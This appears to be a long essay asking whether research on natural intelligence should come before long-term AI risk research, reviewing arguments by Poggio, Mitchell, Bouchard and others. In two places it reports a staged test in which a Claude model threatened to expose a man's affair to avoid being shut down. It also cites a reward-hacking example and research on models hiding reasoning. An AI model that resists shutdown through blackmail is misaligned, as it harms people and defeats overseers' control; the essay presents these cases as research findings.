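# Should the study of natural intelligence come before research on long-term AI risk?

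## The two research programmes and what priority between them means

Biological cognition research and long-term artificial intelligence (AI) risk research sometimes compete for the same money and people. Biological cognition research is the study of how human and animal brains and bodies perceive, learn, reason and choose; it includes neuroscience, psychology and the study of animal minds. Long-term AI risk research is technical and policy work to prevent catastrophic harm, including loss of human control, from AI systems more capable than today's. Some scientists hold that research on brains should come first because people cannot judge or prevent the dangers of something they do not understand. Others answer that dangerous AI may be built before scientists understand the mind. The disagreement became public in 2014 and 2015. It is hard to settle, partly because "should come first" can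 mean several things.

### What the researchers do

Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018), an essay from the university's AI institute, describes the central question of brain research as how human intelligence emerges from some 100 billion neurons and the 100 trillion synapses that connect them. Some of this research needs no brain scanner. In one experiment the essay describes, researchers use sleight of hand to show a baby one toy passing through a wall and another hanging in the air. When the baby gets to play with both toys, it pushes the first against solid surfaces and drops the second, and does not do the reverse. It seems that even a baby has some model of how objects behave and investigates where that model failed.

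Other researchers start from the wiring. A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the connections between them. By September 2026 the Janelia research campus in the United States had released the connectome of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, with computing help from Google. The newsletter Popular AI, in *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026), puts the count at about 166,700 neurons. Hobbyists soon connected simulations of the map to video games. The neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault examined the code where he could find it. His *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) reports that most of the demonstrations did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and that the simulated fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. Researchers with a wiring map still have to explain what the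 fly does with its wiring.

Long-term AI risk research concerns systems more capable than today's, which do not exist yet, so much of the technical work involves looking for small versions of the feared failure in existing systems. The central problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, gives a simple example of misalignment. Developers rewarded a program for collecting points in a computer race, assuming it would learn to win. Instead, it learned to drive in circles collecting points and did not win the race.

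One project of this kind is the AI company Anthropic's testing of its models Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Brookings reports that in one staged scenario, a model sometimes threatened to reveal a man's extramarital affair if he shut it down before it had finished its task. The testers wanted to see such behaviour while people could still switch the system off and study it. The lessons may not carry over to far more capable systems, and Brookings claims only that they "might provide valuable clues".

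### Two contrasts inside one question

People who ask "brains or AI risk?" are comparing two subjects. They often also compare, without saying so, work that brings benefits soon with work that brings them late, if ever. The table separates these two comparisons.

| | Near pay-off | Distant pay-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Brains** | Speech prostheses: implants that turn brain activity into words for people who have lost clear speech | Whole brain emulation: a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does |
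| **AI** | Bias audits: checks on whether a system already in use treats groups of people unfairly | Alignment of future systems: making AI more capable than today's pursue the goals its makers or users intend |

A speech prosthesis has already changed at least one patient's life. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man who was paralysed and barely able to articulate because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the motor nerves. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network converts the recorded activity into probabilities for the sounds of English every 80 milliseconds, and a language model picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. Over nearly two years he used the device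 at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. In tests with sentences on a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of words right. It was less accurate in everyday conversation, where he rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, including those he corrected himself, and about 53% were exactly right immediately.

Whole brain emulation is nowhere near that. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides the task into recording what a brain does, mapping how it is built, and running the resulting model in a body. Scanners outside the skull cannot pick out single neurons, so even the recording needs other tools. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said it had joined an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain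 emulation of a fruit fly*, the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one, but it had not released the new part of its work, the link between brain and body. Six months later, Mineault wrote about the newer fly map that "we have not uploaded flies". On the Stanford figure, a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as that map.

On the AI side, work on near-term harms addresses the damage that deployed AI systems do now or will soon do, including bias, fraud and disinformation. A bias audit, for example, might compare how often a hiring program rejects equally qualified men and women, and the employer can act on the answer straight away. Research on aligning future systems has no comparable user, since its success would consist of preventing a catastrophe.

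Someone might judge the speech prosthesis more worthwhile than the alignment of future systems. These projects are diagonally opposite in the table, so they differ in both subject and waiting time. If the prosthesis is preferred because it lets a paralysed man talk to his family today, the preference rests on how soon the benefit arrives, and the same reasoning favours bias audits over whole brain emulation. If it is preferred because brains are the better subject, then whole brain emulation should also be preferred to bias audits, which an advocate for today's patients may not want to say.

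Some participants stay within one row. Brookings urged policymakers and AI researchers to spend most of their effort on urgent AI harms and less on existential risk. That ranking relied on its judgement in July 2025 that general intelligence in machines was still remote, and it implies nothing about whether to study brains. Research in one row can also draw on research in another. The prosthesis works as well as it does partly because its makers adopted the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

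### Four meanings of priority

Priority can mean order, where one field goes first because the other depends on its results, as a builder needs a survey of the ground before pouring concrete. A single useful piece of AI risk research that does not depend on a theory of the brain would refute the strict version of this claim. A looser version, that the most important AI risk research needs such a theory, might still be true. Order also implies little about cost, since a survey usually costs much less than the house.

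Priority can also mean a larger total budget. But two equally important fields could reasonably have very different budgets if work in one costs more than work in the other. Mapping a nervous system requires electron microscopes and large-scale computing, whereas some AI risk research is philosophical work that needs almost no equipment.

A funder, by contrast, has to decide where to send the next dollar. The good done by adding one more dollar or researcher to a field is the field's marginal value, which can differ greatly from its total value. Suppose, for example, that the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its budget, so that every doubling of the budget adds the same amount. If *a* is the field's importance and *m* is its budget, the next dollar adds roughly *a*/*m*. If one field is ten times as important as another and has a thousand times the money, its next dollar does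 one hundredth as much good. Real fields need not follow this curve, and a large field may offer an excellent opportunity that nobody has funded. But anyone who argues that brain research should get the next dollar because it matters more also needs to make a claim about budgets and returns.

Finally, people sometimes use "priority" to mean priority for public attention, including headlines, hearings, ministers' time and what ordinary people worry about. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this kind of point in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), when he called fears of computers running amok "a waste of emotional energy". Someone could agree with him about that and still fund a few hundred specialists to study the risk.

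In *"Turing+" Questions* (2015), the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio called research on intelligence a top priority for society and wanted it greatly expanded, which is a view about budgets. He also wanted safety measures in place and probably constant monitoring, perhaps by an independent supranational body. He evidently did not hold the strict view about order, that precautions must wait until the science is finished.

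### How the dispute began

In May 2014, while the science-fiction film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in the British newspaper the *Independent*. They argued that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. They also complained that the problem received "little serious research" outside a few non-profit institutes, which is a complaint about budgets in the terms above.

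In December Hawking gave a shorter warning that made headlines around the world, telling the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Hawking, who also had ALS, was answering a question about an upgrade to the system he spoke through, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. The article also quotes the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had called AI "our biggest existential threat".

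People who worked on robots or studied minds replied to the fear of AI more than to the complaint about research. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years, because recent progress in machine learning had produced nothing like intentions or an understanding of the world. He was just as critical of enthusiasts for brain simulation, and wanted to see a simulated worm produce all of a worm's behaviour before he would believe in a simulated human cortex. Brooks therefore gives little support to either side, since he doubted both the danger of AI and one of the most ambitious projects in brain research.

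In January 2015 the website Edge published answers to its annual question, which was what people thought about machines that think. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* counted nearly 200 replies from intellectuals, and Rhodes found in *What do psychologists think about machines that think?* (2015) that scores of them were from psychologists. Pinker held that there was plenty of time to plan and that engineers would build in safeguards as they went. He added that a machine has no reason to want power merely because it is clever, and that people who think otherwise are projecting the psychology of ambitious male primates onto it. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik came closer to claiming that progress in AI depends on understanding natural intelligence. She wrote in *Can Machines Ever Be As Smart As Three-Year-Olds?* (2015) that nobody understood how small children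 come up with good new hypotheses, and that until somebody did, the largest computers would be "no match for the smallest and weakest humans". If she was right, people's ignorance about the mind gave them some protection from AI.

People who took the risk seriously thought the debate had gone wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), remarked in *A Difficult Topic* (2015) that people form opinions on the subject too quickly and fit new ideas into familiar clichés. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the non-profits that Hawking and his co-authors had named, praised Brooks in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) for dispelling myths about current AI, but complained that the wider debate had come to be about people's associations with the word "AI" rather than Bostrom's actual claims.

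The debate does not, however, divide brain scientists from AI researchers. On 11 January 2015, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), AI scientists and safety researchers published a joint call for research on how to make AI robust and beneficial. Its text, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), includes the demand that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories included the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. They did not ask anyone to stop studying brains, and they named neuroscience among the fields whose exchange with AI had been fruitful. Four days later, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots noted at the time, Musk announced $10 million in grants for such research, so the argument now concerned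 funding as well as opinions.

### What the case for brains first has to establish

How much a defender of brain research has to prove depends on the meaning of priority. Someone who wants only the next dollar to go to brain research can concede that AI risk research is possible today. Someone who wants AI risk research to wait has taken on a good deal more, because a prerequisite that arrives after the danger is of no use. The full case needs a yes to each of these questions:

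1. Must people understand natural intelligence before they can judge or reduce the dangers of advanced AI?
2. Do engineers need the same understanding to build an AI system capable enough to be dangerous?
3. Will the science arrive in time, so that research on long-term AI risk can safely wait for it?
4. Will findings about brains help people make AI systems safe?
5. Will those findings do more for safety than they do to hasten dangerous AI?
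6. Do people alive now gain more from brain research than from work on long-term AI risk, and does concern with that risk come at their expense?
7. Will the next dollar, or the next researcher, do more good in brain research than in AI risk research?

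## The argument that a science of intelligence must come first

Tomaso Poggio, Melanie Mitchell and Yarrow Bouchard have given different reasons to think that people must understand intelligence before they can judge or reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Poggio thinks intelligence consists of too many separate problems for a superhuman machine to arrive suddenly. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the kind of machine people fear is based on a mistaken picture of the mind. Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, thinks nobody can prepare for a machine without knowing how it will work. Poggio's argument gives no reason to delay research on long-term AI risk. Bouchard's goes furthest, because it would make most of that research premature at present.

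### Many problems, many Nobel prizes

When he wrote *Is Research in Intelligence an Existential Risk?* (2014), Poggio was director of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, a research centre based at MIT with money from the US National Science Foundation. He said openly that he was speaking for his collaborators, who had something to lose if the public came to fear their work. A revised version appeared on Edge a few weeks later. Together the two essays contain roughly this argument:

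1. Human intelligence is a set of rather independent abilities, each of which poses its own scientific problem.
2. Researchers are very unlikely to solve all these problems at the same time.
3. So a superhuman machine is unlikely to appear suddenly.
4. Progress on intelligence, in people or in machines, speeds up progress on every other great scientific problem.
5. So society should greatly expand research on intelligence.

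Poggio's evidence for independence comes from the visual system. Identifying an object and identifying a face seem to be the same kind of task, yet they involve rather distinct parts of the visual cortex. He also compared the words "intelligence" and "life". In the first half of the twentieth century, popular science journals wrote about the problem of life as if biologists would discover a single substance that explained it. Biologists instead found many separate problems, and Poggio expected the same of intelligence: "not one but many Nobel prizes".

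Alan Turing proposed calling a machine intelligent if its answers to questions could pass for a person's. Poggio and his colleagues set a more demanding standard. They wanted a model to answer a longer list of questions, such as what is in a picture, who is in it and what this girl is thinking about this boy, and to match human physiology as well as human behaviour. That is a reasonable test of whether somebody understands the brain, but a machine might fail it and still be dangerous, since it could outwit people while working nothing like a brain.

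The argument that machine intelligence won't arrive suddenly because intelligence consists of many problems is also weaker than it looks. Suppose there are ten independent problems, and researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving any given one. Because solutions accumulate, researchers have about a 65% chance of solving all ten within thirty years, even though the chance of solving all ten in the same year is only one in ten billion. The machine might then improve abruptly when they solved the last problem. A dangerous machine also wouldn't need all ten solutions. A program that couldn't tell one face from another might still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

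Poggio seems to have seen part of this. In 2014 he asked only that people be "responsible and watchful". In the Edge version he added the safety measures and the constant monitoring. He justified the monitoring by saying that combining technologies of intelligence creates a "supralinear" risk, presumably one greater than the sum of the risks from each. If much of the danger comes from combining these technologies, somebody has to study the combinations before the separate sciences are finished.

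The remaining argument is Poggio's claim that intelligence research has a multiplier effect, since almost any progress in making people smarter, or in building machines that help them think, would lead to advances everywhere else. This may well be true, and it is a good reason to fund the science of intelligence. But the research he wanted to expand includes AI itself, so the claim gives no reason to study brains before machines. And if better thinking helps every field, it also helps research on AI risk, but that is hardly a reason to delay that research.

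Poggio's more recent work makes it harder to rely on the premise that intelligence is many separate problems. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) compare today's AI with electricity between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, when people could build useful devices but had no theory of them. They propose two principles that they think underlie intelligence in both brains and machines.

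Poggio and Gabrieli are more confident in the principle of sparse compositionality, the idea that the patterns worth learning are built up from small steps, each of which takes only a few inputs. An invented example shows why this would help a learner. If a rule has eight inputs, each with ten possible values, a learner who treats it as one big table has 100 million entries to fill in. But if the rule combines pairs of inputs into one of ten results, then combines pairs of those results, and so on until one result remains, it has seven steps, each with a table of 100 entries. The learner then needs to fill in only 700. Poggio and Gabrieli argue that every rule a computer can work out efficiently has this kind of structure, and that this is why neural networks with many layers do so well.

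Poggio and Gabrieli admit that the other principle, genericity, is more of a conjecture. Engineers usually train a neural network by changing its settings a little at a time in whichever direction reduces its errors. This works only if small changes give some hint of the right direction. Poggio and Gabrieli suppose that real-world patterns give such hints because they contain simple trends that a network can pick up early.

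None of this flatly contradicts Poggio's 2014 position, since a field can have one theory and thousands of separate problems, as biology does with evolution. But if a few principles let one method of learning acquire many abilities, engineers do not need a separate breakthrough for each ability, and the argument that a sudden arrival was unlikely assumed that they did.

Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text, are some evidence for this. In a conversation published by the Poggio Lab, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, recalls that he knew nobody in 2015 who expected next-word prediction to produce general intelligence. In 2021 he talked to LaMDA, an early Google language model, and found that it could write a short working program, analyse a short poem and explain why a joke was funny. He concluded that the rest was a matter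 of scale and adjustment. He says most specialists still disagree with him about whether such models have general intelligence. Even if the specialists are right, one training method produced all three results without anyone first working out the science behind any of them.

### A superintelligence without common sense

Mitchell's target is the idea of superintelligence, which Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Mitchell, in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), responded to Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Russell asks readers to imagine a superintelligent climate control system whose job is to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and which decides that the solution is to get rid of all the people. Mitchell finds this machine incoherent. It is supposed to surpass everyone in general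 wisdom and social skills, yet it lacks the sense to see that nobody wanted that. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is a strongly integrated system, and its parts, including emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, cannot easily come apart.
2. So a machine with general intelligence would have common sense, values and social judgement.
3. These would temper the way it pursued its objectives.
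4. So a machine with vast general intelligence and no common sense is probably a myth.
5. So, until people understand intelligence better, speculation about aligning such a machine is no basis for policy.

Mitchell borrows an illustration from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". A person's neurons do something like very fast calculation all the time, but nobody can use them directly to add up a grocery bill. The conscious mind has no access to that machinery, and is probably better off without it. Mitchell thinks the same would be true of a thinking computer, so it would not simply combine human flexibility with a computer's speed and precision. But people get around their own slow arithmetic by using a calculator, and a thinking computer could do the same.

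Mitchell admits that she cannot prove the claim about integration. Even if it is true, the argument is weak where it concludes that a machine with common sense would be tempered by it. Russell claims that a machine with the wrong objective and more intelligence than its makers will defeat them, and this does not require the machine to misunderstand people. It could use common sense to work out what people want, including that they want to stay alive, and still give that no weight when it acts.

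Mitchell also objects that nobody will be able to "insert" objectives into a generally intelligent machine, because its objectives will develop along with the rest of its mind as it lives in human society. Russell's view is closer to hers on this point than the exchange suggests. In *Human Compatible*, he proposes that engineers stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from how people behave. If objectives develop through experience, researchers have a reason to study how that happens and what can go wrong. Mitchell expected general intelligence in machines to take many decades, if not centuries. Russell and Bostrom reply that even a small chance of something so dangerous in the foreseeable future is reason enough to start preparing. Russell and Mitchell took opposite sides of the question again in a public debate in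 February 2021.

That year Mitchell also published a paper on four fallacies that she thinks make people overconfident about AI. People mistake progress on narrow tasks for progress towards general intelligence. They assume that tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines. They give programs flattering names, so that a program with a high score on a "question answering" test seems to understand questions. And they treat intelligence as entirely in the brain, although much evidence from psychology and neuroscience ties human thought to the body.

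Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote a sympathetic reply. He accepted the point about names and gave "planning" as his favourite example, since a chess program searching through millions of positions is doing something very unlike a person planning a holiday. But he thought the lesson about easy and hard tasks also applied in reverse. If chess and Go proved easier for machines than anyone had expected, mathematics and physics might too. Another reader objected that chess is a finite game on a small board, whereas mathematics is open-ended. The results so far favour Ngo. Mitchell herself now reports that AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and have helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics.

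Ngo disagreed most about embodied thought. He found the idea too vague to support much, since some AI systems already combine images with words and others already perceive and act. His next point seems to be the best reply to Mitchell's whole argument. Even if advanced AI systems will have emotions, a strong sense of self and a commonsense understanding of the world, so do sociopaths, and nobody would want a sociopath to have superhuman intelligence. Mitchell could answer that sociopaths lack the values and social judgement that she also includes in general intelligence. But plenty of sociopaths plan, persuade and run organisations, so a mind can apparently lack those values and still have most of the abilities that make it dangerous.

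Mitchell's latest essay raises a further difficulty for her view of 2019. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) she describes language models as "jagged": they do very well on some hard problems and then fail, in ways no person would, on easy ones that look similar. She attributes this partly to how they learn. A language model has no body, no conception of itself and no desires of its own, and it predicts words where a child would go and investigate. (The subtitle, "The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs", is no sign that she has come round to Russell's fears. She explains in *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"* that the journal chose the title, and that she had suggested "The Nature of AI's Intelligence".)

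In 2019, Mitchell argued that great mental power comes bundled with common sense. In 2026 she describes machines that have the power without the common sense. She can say without contradiction that these machines lack general intelligence, but then a machine may not need general intelligence, in her sense, to do a great deal of harm. Russell's climate controller, which is highly competent but has a serious blind spot, looks more like a jagged intelligence than like the integrated mind that Mitchell said would have to take its place.

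Mitchell also warns that metaphors for AI can influence how it is regulated. Some scholars think of language models as a cultural technology, like writing, libraries or markets, and expect AI to change society gradually, as other technologies have. Regulators who accept this picture may treat AI much as they treat cars or medical devices. Those who picture an agent that might go "rogue" will want stronger measures, such as limits on the computing power that companies use for training. Mitchell is right to worry that regulators may choose a policy to fit a metaphor before anyone has looked at the evidence. But researchers can collect much of the evidence without choosing a metaphor. For example, Anthropic's testers watched a model threaten to expose a man's affair, and they did not have to decide whether the model was an agent or a cultural technology to do so.

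Mitchell now asks for better testing, which may be the most useful form of her case. She gives the example of a neural network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions with high accuracy. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to rulers. Psychologists who study babies and animals constantly face this problem, and they have spent years learning to design control experiments that rule out such shortcuts. Mitchell complains that AI researchers have not generally adopted their methods. The study of AI risk does need these methods from the science of natural minds, but they already exist, and researchers can borrow them this year without waiting for a theory of intelligence.

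Other scientists want a science of consciousness first, or at least soon. Axel Cleeremans, Liad Mudrik and Anil Seth argued in 2025 that advances in AI have made this urgent, because engineers might create a conscious system, perhaps by accident, before anybody knows how to recognise one. People might then mistreat a being that can suffer, or make sacrifices for a machine that feels nothing. Here understanding arguably has to come first, since nobody can say whether a test detects consciousness without some account of what it is. But the question mainly concerns what people might owe to machines. A system could deceive its operators or disable a power grid whether or not it felt anything, so research on those dangers does not have to wait for the answer.

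### Preparing for an unknown machine

Bouchard's argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, was writing to effective altruists, in the hope that the collapse of an AI bubble would make them think again about how soon AGI will come, and in the fear that they would explain the collapse away instead. The more interesting argument emerged in discussion with readers. Bouchard accepts that AGI is possible and that people will probably build it eventually, but denies that anyone can usefully prepare for it now:

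1. To know whether AGI is dangerous, when it might arrive and what would make it safe, people need to know how it will work.
2. There are many rival theories of how minds work, and no good grounds for betting on one of them.
3. A safety measure designed for the wrong theory may do nothing, or may do harm.
4. So money meant to reduce the risk has to go first towards finding the right theory, which is what basic science does anyway.

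Bouchard illustrates this with physics. Suppose physicists suspect that the universe's fundamental laws might cause it to end spontaneously, and that people might be able to prevent it. Whether the danger is real, how soon it might strike and what would stop it all depend on which fundamental theory is correct. Physicists count something like 10<sup>500</sup> variations of string theory alone, and some think string theory is a mistake. If someone had $10 billion to reduce the risk, it seems they could only spend it on the same physics research that governments already fund, and calling the project "existential risk reduction" would not change how to spend the money.

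This is a good analogy, and it shows how people can take a precautionary attitude and still not know which precaution to take. But physicists have faced a similar question. In 1999 some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might set off a catastrophe, possibly by making empty space collapse into a different state. Four physicists examined the danger, including Frank Wilczek, who later signed the *Independent* article with Hawking. They did not have a final theory of physics, but they could point out that cosmic rays had been causing comparably violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the universe. So people can sometimes judge a danger without a fundamental theory if they have the right kind of evidence. There is no such natural record for superhuman AI, and AI researchers have to produce their evidence by experiment.

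The collider also differs from Bouchard's universe because people were building it and could have switched it off, run it at lower energy or never finished it. People would also build any AGI, so they can take some precautions without having a view about how minds work. For example, a government can require companies to report what they are training, and a company can guard its models against theft.

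Bouchard also argues from the number of possible theories. If the correct theory of mind took just 100 bits to write down, there would be 2<sup>100</sup> candidates, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. (Bouchard gives the figure as 10,000, which understates the case.) But the number of possibilities is little help in deciding how to act. A house can catch fire in countless ways, and a smoke alarm works for most of them. The decision should depend on how likely each theory is, given the evidence, and whether a measure would help under many theories or only one.

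The strongest reply in the discussion seems to have come from David Mathers, a professional forecaster who argued with Bouchard at length. Bouchard had said that research on current models would teach us almost nothing about AGI because AGI will be too different. Mathers asked why, in that case, doing more science would prepare anyone for AGI. Scientists can study only the minds and machines that exist. If lessons from these carry over to AGI, safety research on current models may carry over as well. If they do not, basic science will not prepare anyone for AGI either.

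Bouchard answered with a comparison to the AI of thirty years ago, when many researchers worked on symbolic systems, programs that follow rules written by people. Bouchard argued that people would probably not know much more about AGI today even if funders had spent a thousand times as much on those systems. Bouchard added that safety research will achieve far more per dollar once people know how to build AGI, and that waiting until then may do no harm.

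Bouchard could give a better answer. Basic scientists look for principles that hold in every case, while safety researchers often look for ways to control one kind of system. General principles are more likely to still apply when the technology changes. But the principles proposed so far come partly from today's AI. Poggio and Gabrieli insist that natural and artificial intelligence "cannot be unrelated", and they count the success of current models as evidence about intelligence in general. Anyone who agrees with them has to expect at least some lessons from current models to carry over to later systems. Some of the lessons of safety research are also quite general already. The program that drove in circles collecting points instead of winning the race had been rewarded for the wrong thing, and that can happen to any machine that learns from rewards, however it works inside.

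Mathers also asked how much of the funding Bouchard objects to depends on one theory being right. He listed seven recent grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work. One paid for a study of whether language models hide reasoning in their text, which would be of little use if AGI turned out not to be a language model. Another paid for research on misalignment, whose usefulness depends on the details. The other five depend much less on how AGI works. They paid for new ways of testing AI systems for risky capabilities, secure methods for letting outsiders evaluate a model, workshops for people entering the field, a workshop on governance, and general support for a governance institute. Bouchard was not persuaded, and thought very little of the current funding made sense as preparation for AGI.

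In the discussion under Bouchard's post, the philosopher Richard Chappell wrote that the question is whether AGI is likely enough to warrant precautions, and that nobody runs an airline or buys insurance by planning only for the most probable outcome. Bouchard agreed that unlikely outcomes matter, and the main argument doesn't depend on denying this. Insurers know what a fire is and roughly how often houses burn, but Bouchard argues that nobody knows the equivalent facts about AGI. Another reader, David T, pointed out that a law that paused AI might do real damage if the systems it stopped would have been harmless and useful to medical researchers. This supports Bouchard's claim that a measure based on the wrong theory may do harm, though it seems to be a much stronger objection to drastic measures than to testing.

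Bouchard compared the case for preparing with the case for defending Earth against alien probes, which at least one Harvard astrophysicist takes seriously. A reader, Mjreard, replied that people understand the physics of space travel well enough to give an alien invasion a very low probability, whereas nobody knows the limits of AI progress. That uncertainty is in tension with Bouchard's own forecast. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. But if the theory of mind is as unsettled as Bouchard says, some of the theories that could still be true presumably imply that AGI is fairly easy to build, and it is hard to see how anyone could rule them out so confidently. Bouchard partly concedes this, and says that such guesses, including Bouchard's own, have very little value.

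The uncertainty also makes it risky to wait for the science. In the discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard asks what evidence there is that anyone can predict when scientists will make a basic discovery, and knows of none. If so, nobody can promise that a theory of intelligence will arrive before AGI. Engineers might stumble on a method that works and leave the explanation for later, as they did with next-word prediction.

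### Boilers before thermodynamics

Engineers have often made machines safer before they had a full theory of them. Agüera y Arcas uses the steam engine to make the opposite point. He compares AI today with the age of steam before Ludwig Boltzmann, the physicist who helped explain heat as the motion of atoms, and concludes that AI needs more basic research. But people built heat engines long before they understood heat, and still found ways to make them less likely to explode.

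Boilers on American steamboats burst so often, and killed so many passengers, that in 1830 the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia set up a federally funded committee to find out why. Its members heated boilers, burst some on purpose and measured how iron and copper lose strength when hot. They also refuted a popular theory that hydrogen forming inside the boiler caused the explosions. They reported in 1836, well before Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson set out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, which required inspectors to test boilers under pressure and engineers to hold licences. Explosions became less common but did not stop. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi and more than a thousand people died.

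Boilers are a counterexample to the strict claim that people cannot make a machine safer until they have a theory of how it works. The committee needed some science specific to hot metal and water levels, which its members got by experimenting on the machines they had. Researchers who stage tests of today's AI models are doing much the same thing.

Bouchard could fairly reply that the committee had boilers to experiment on, whereas nobody has an AGI. The engineers could also learn from one disaster after another because each killed relatively few people. If the first serious loss of control over an AI system could not be reversed, people would have no such chance to learn. That risk makes the comparison less reassuring, but it hardly favours waiting, because people who may get only one attempt have more reason to practise on weaker systems first.

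The history of the safety valve shows that a safety measure can work on a later technology that its inventor could not have foreseen, if the two technologies are similar enough. Around 1680 the French physicist Denis Papin fitted a safety valve to a pressure cooker he had invented for softening bones. Thomas Newcomen did not build his steam engine until 1712, and high-pressure engines, for which a safety valve mattered most, came into use only around 1800. Papin could not have described such an engine, let alone its theory, but his valve worked on it because the engine and the cooker both held steam under pressure. It would have been useless on a water wheel. Bouchard expects AGI to have little in common with today's models beyond running on computers and probably using some kind of neural network. If that is right, much of today's safety research may not apply to AGI. If engineers instead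 reach AGI by extending the methods they already use, current research on testing language models may carry over, as Papin's valve did.

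## Whether capable AI depends on understanding the brain

Engineers stumbled on next-word prediction without a theory of the mind, but they may need one to build a dangerous machine. If they cannot build such a machine until scientists understand the brain, ignorance protects people, as Gopnik's remark about three-year-olds implied, and research on long-term AI risk can wait. This condition fails if even one route to dangerous AI avoids neuroscience, however much neuroscience has helped along the others. It also fails if engineers need to know only a little about the brain, because they could then build the machine long before anyone had explained the mind.

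### What AI took from the brain and what it found elsewhere

Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, call neuroscience a key driver of progress in AI. The paper has 27 authors, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. Their claim is surely right about the artificial neuron. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an idealised nerve cell that fires when the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and showed that networks of such cells can carry out logic. When John von Neumann set out the design of the modern digital computer two years later, theirs was the only paper he cited, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*.

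Hinton thinks the neural network itself is neuroscience's main contribution to AI. At MIT CBMM's 2023 *CBMM10 Panel*, which Poggio chaired, he said it was not initially plausible that a big network of simple units could do complicated things just by changing the strength of its connections. People tried it because of what they knew about brains. He also mentioned smaller contributions, such as dropout, which trains a network while randomly switching off some of its units. The idea came from thinking about real neurons, which sometimes fail to fire when they should.

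Convolutional networks, which transformed computer vision, grew out of research on the brain. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats and found that each responds to light in its own small region of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima based an artificial network on their work in 1980, and in 1989 LeCun and his colleagues built the first practical version, which read handwritten digits. But in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) went back to the original recordings and found that they contradict the central assumption of these networks.

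A convolutional network uses the same detector at every position in a picture, but the cells Hubel and Wiesel studied differed from one another. They responded to regions that varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field in width, compared with about 1 degree for the area of sharpest vision. Although the assumption of identical detectors is false for these cells, it is a large part of what made the networks practical, because it leaves far fewer connection strengths to learn. A detector that looks at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 connection strengths. Learning a separate detector for each of 10,000 positions would require learning 250,000 of them, rather than 25 for one shared detector.

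Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, also owes less to the brain than people often assume. Its best-known method is temporal difference learning. The program keeps an estimate, *V*, of how much reward it can expect from each situation. After every step it calculates an error:

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next situation) − *V*(last situation)

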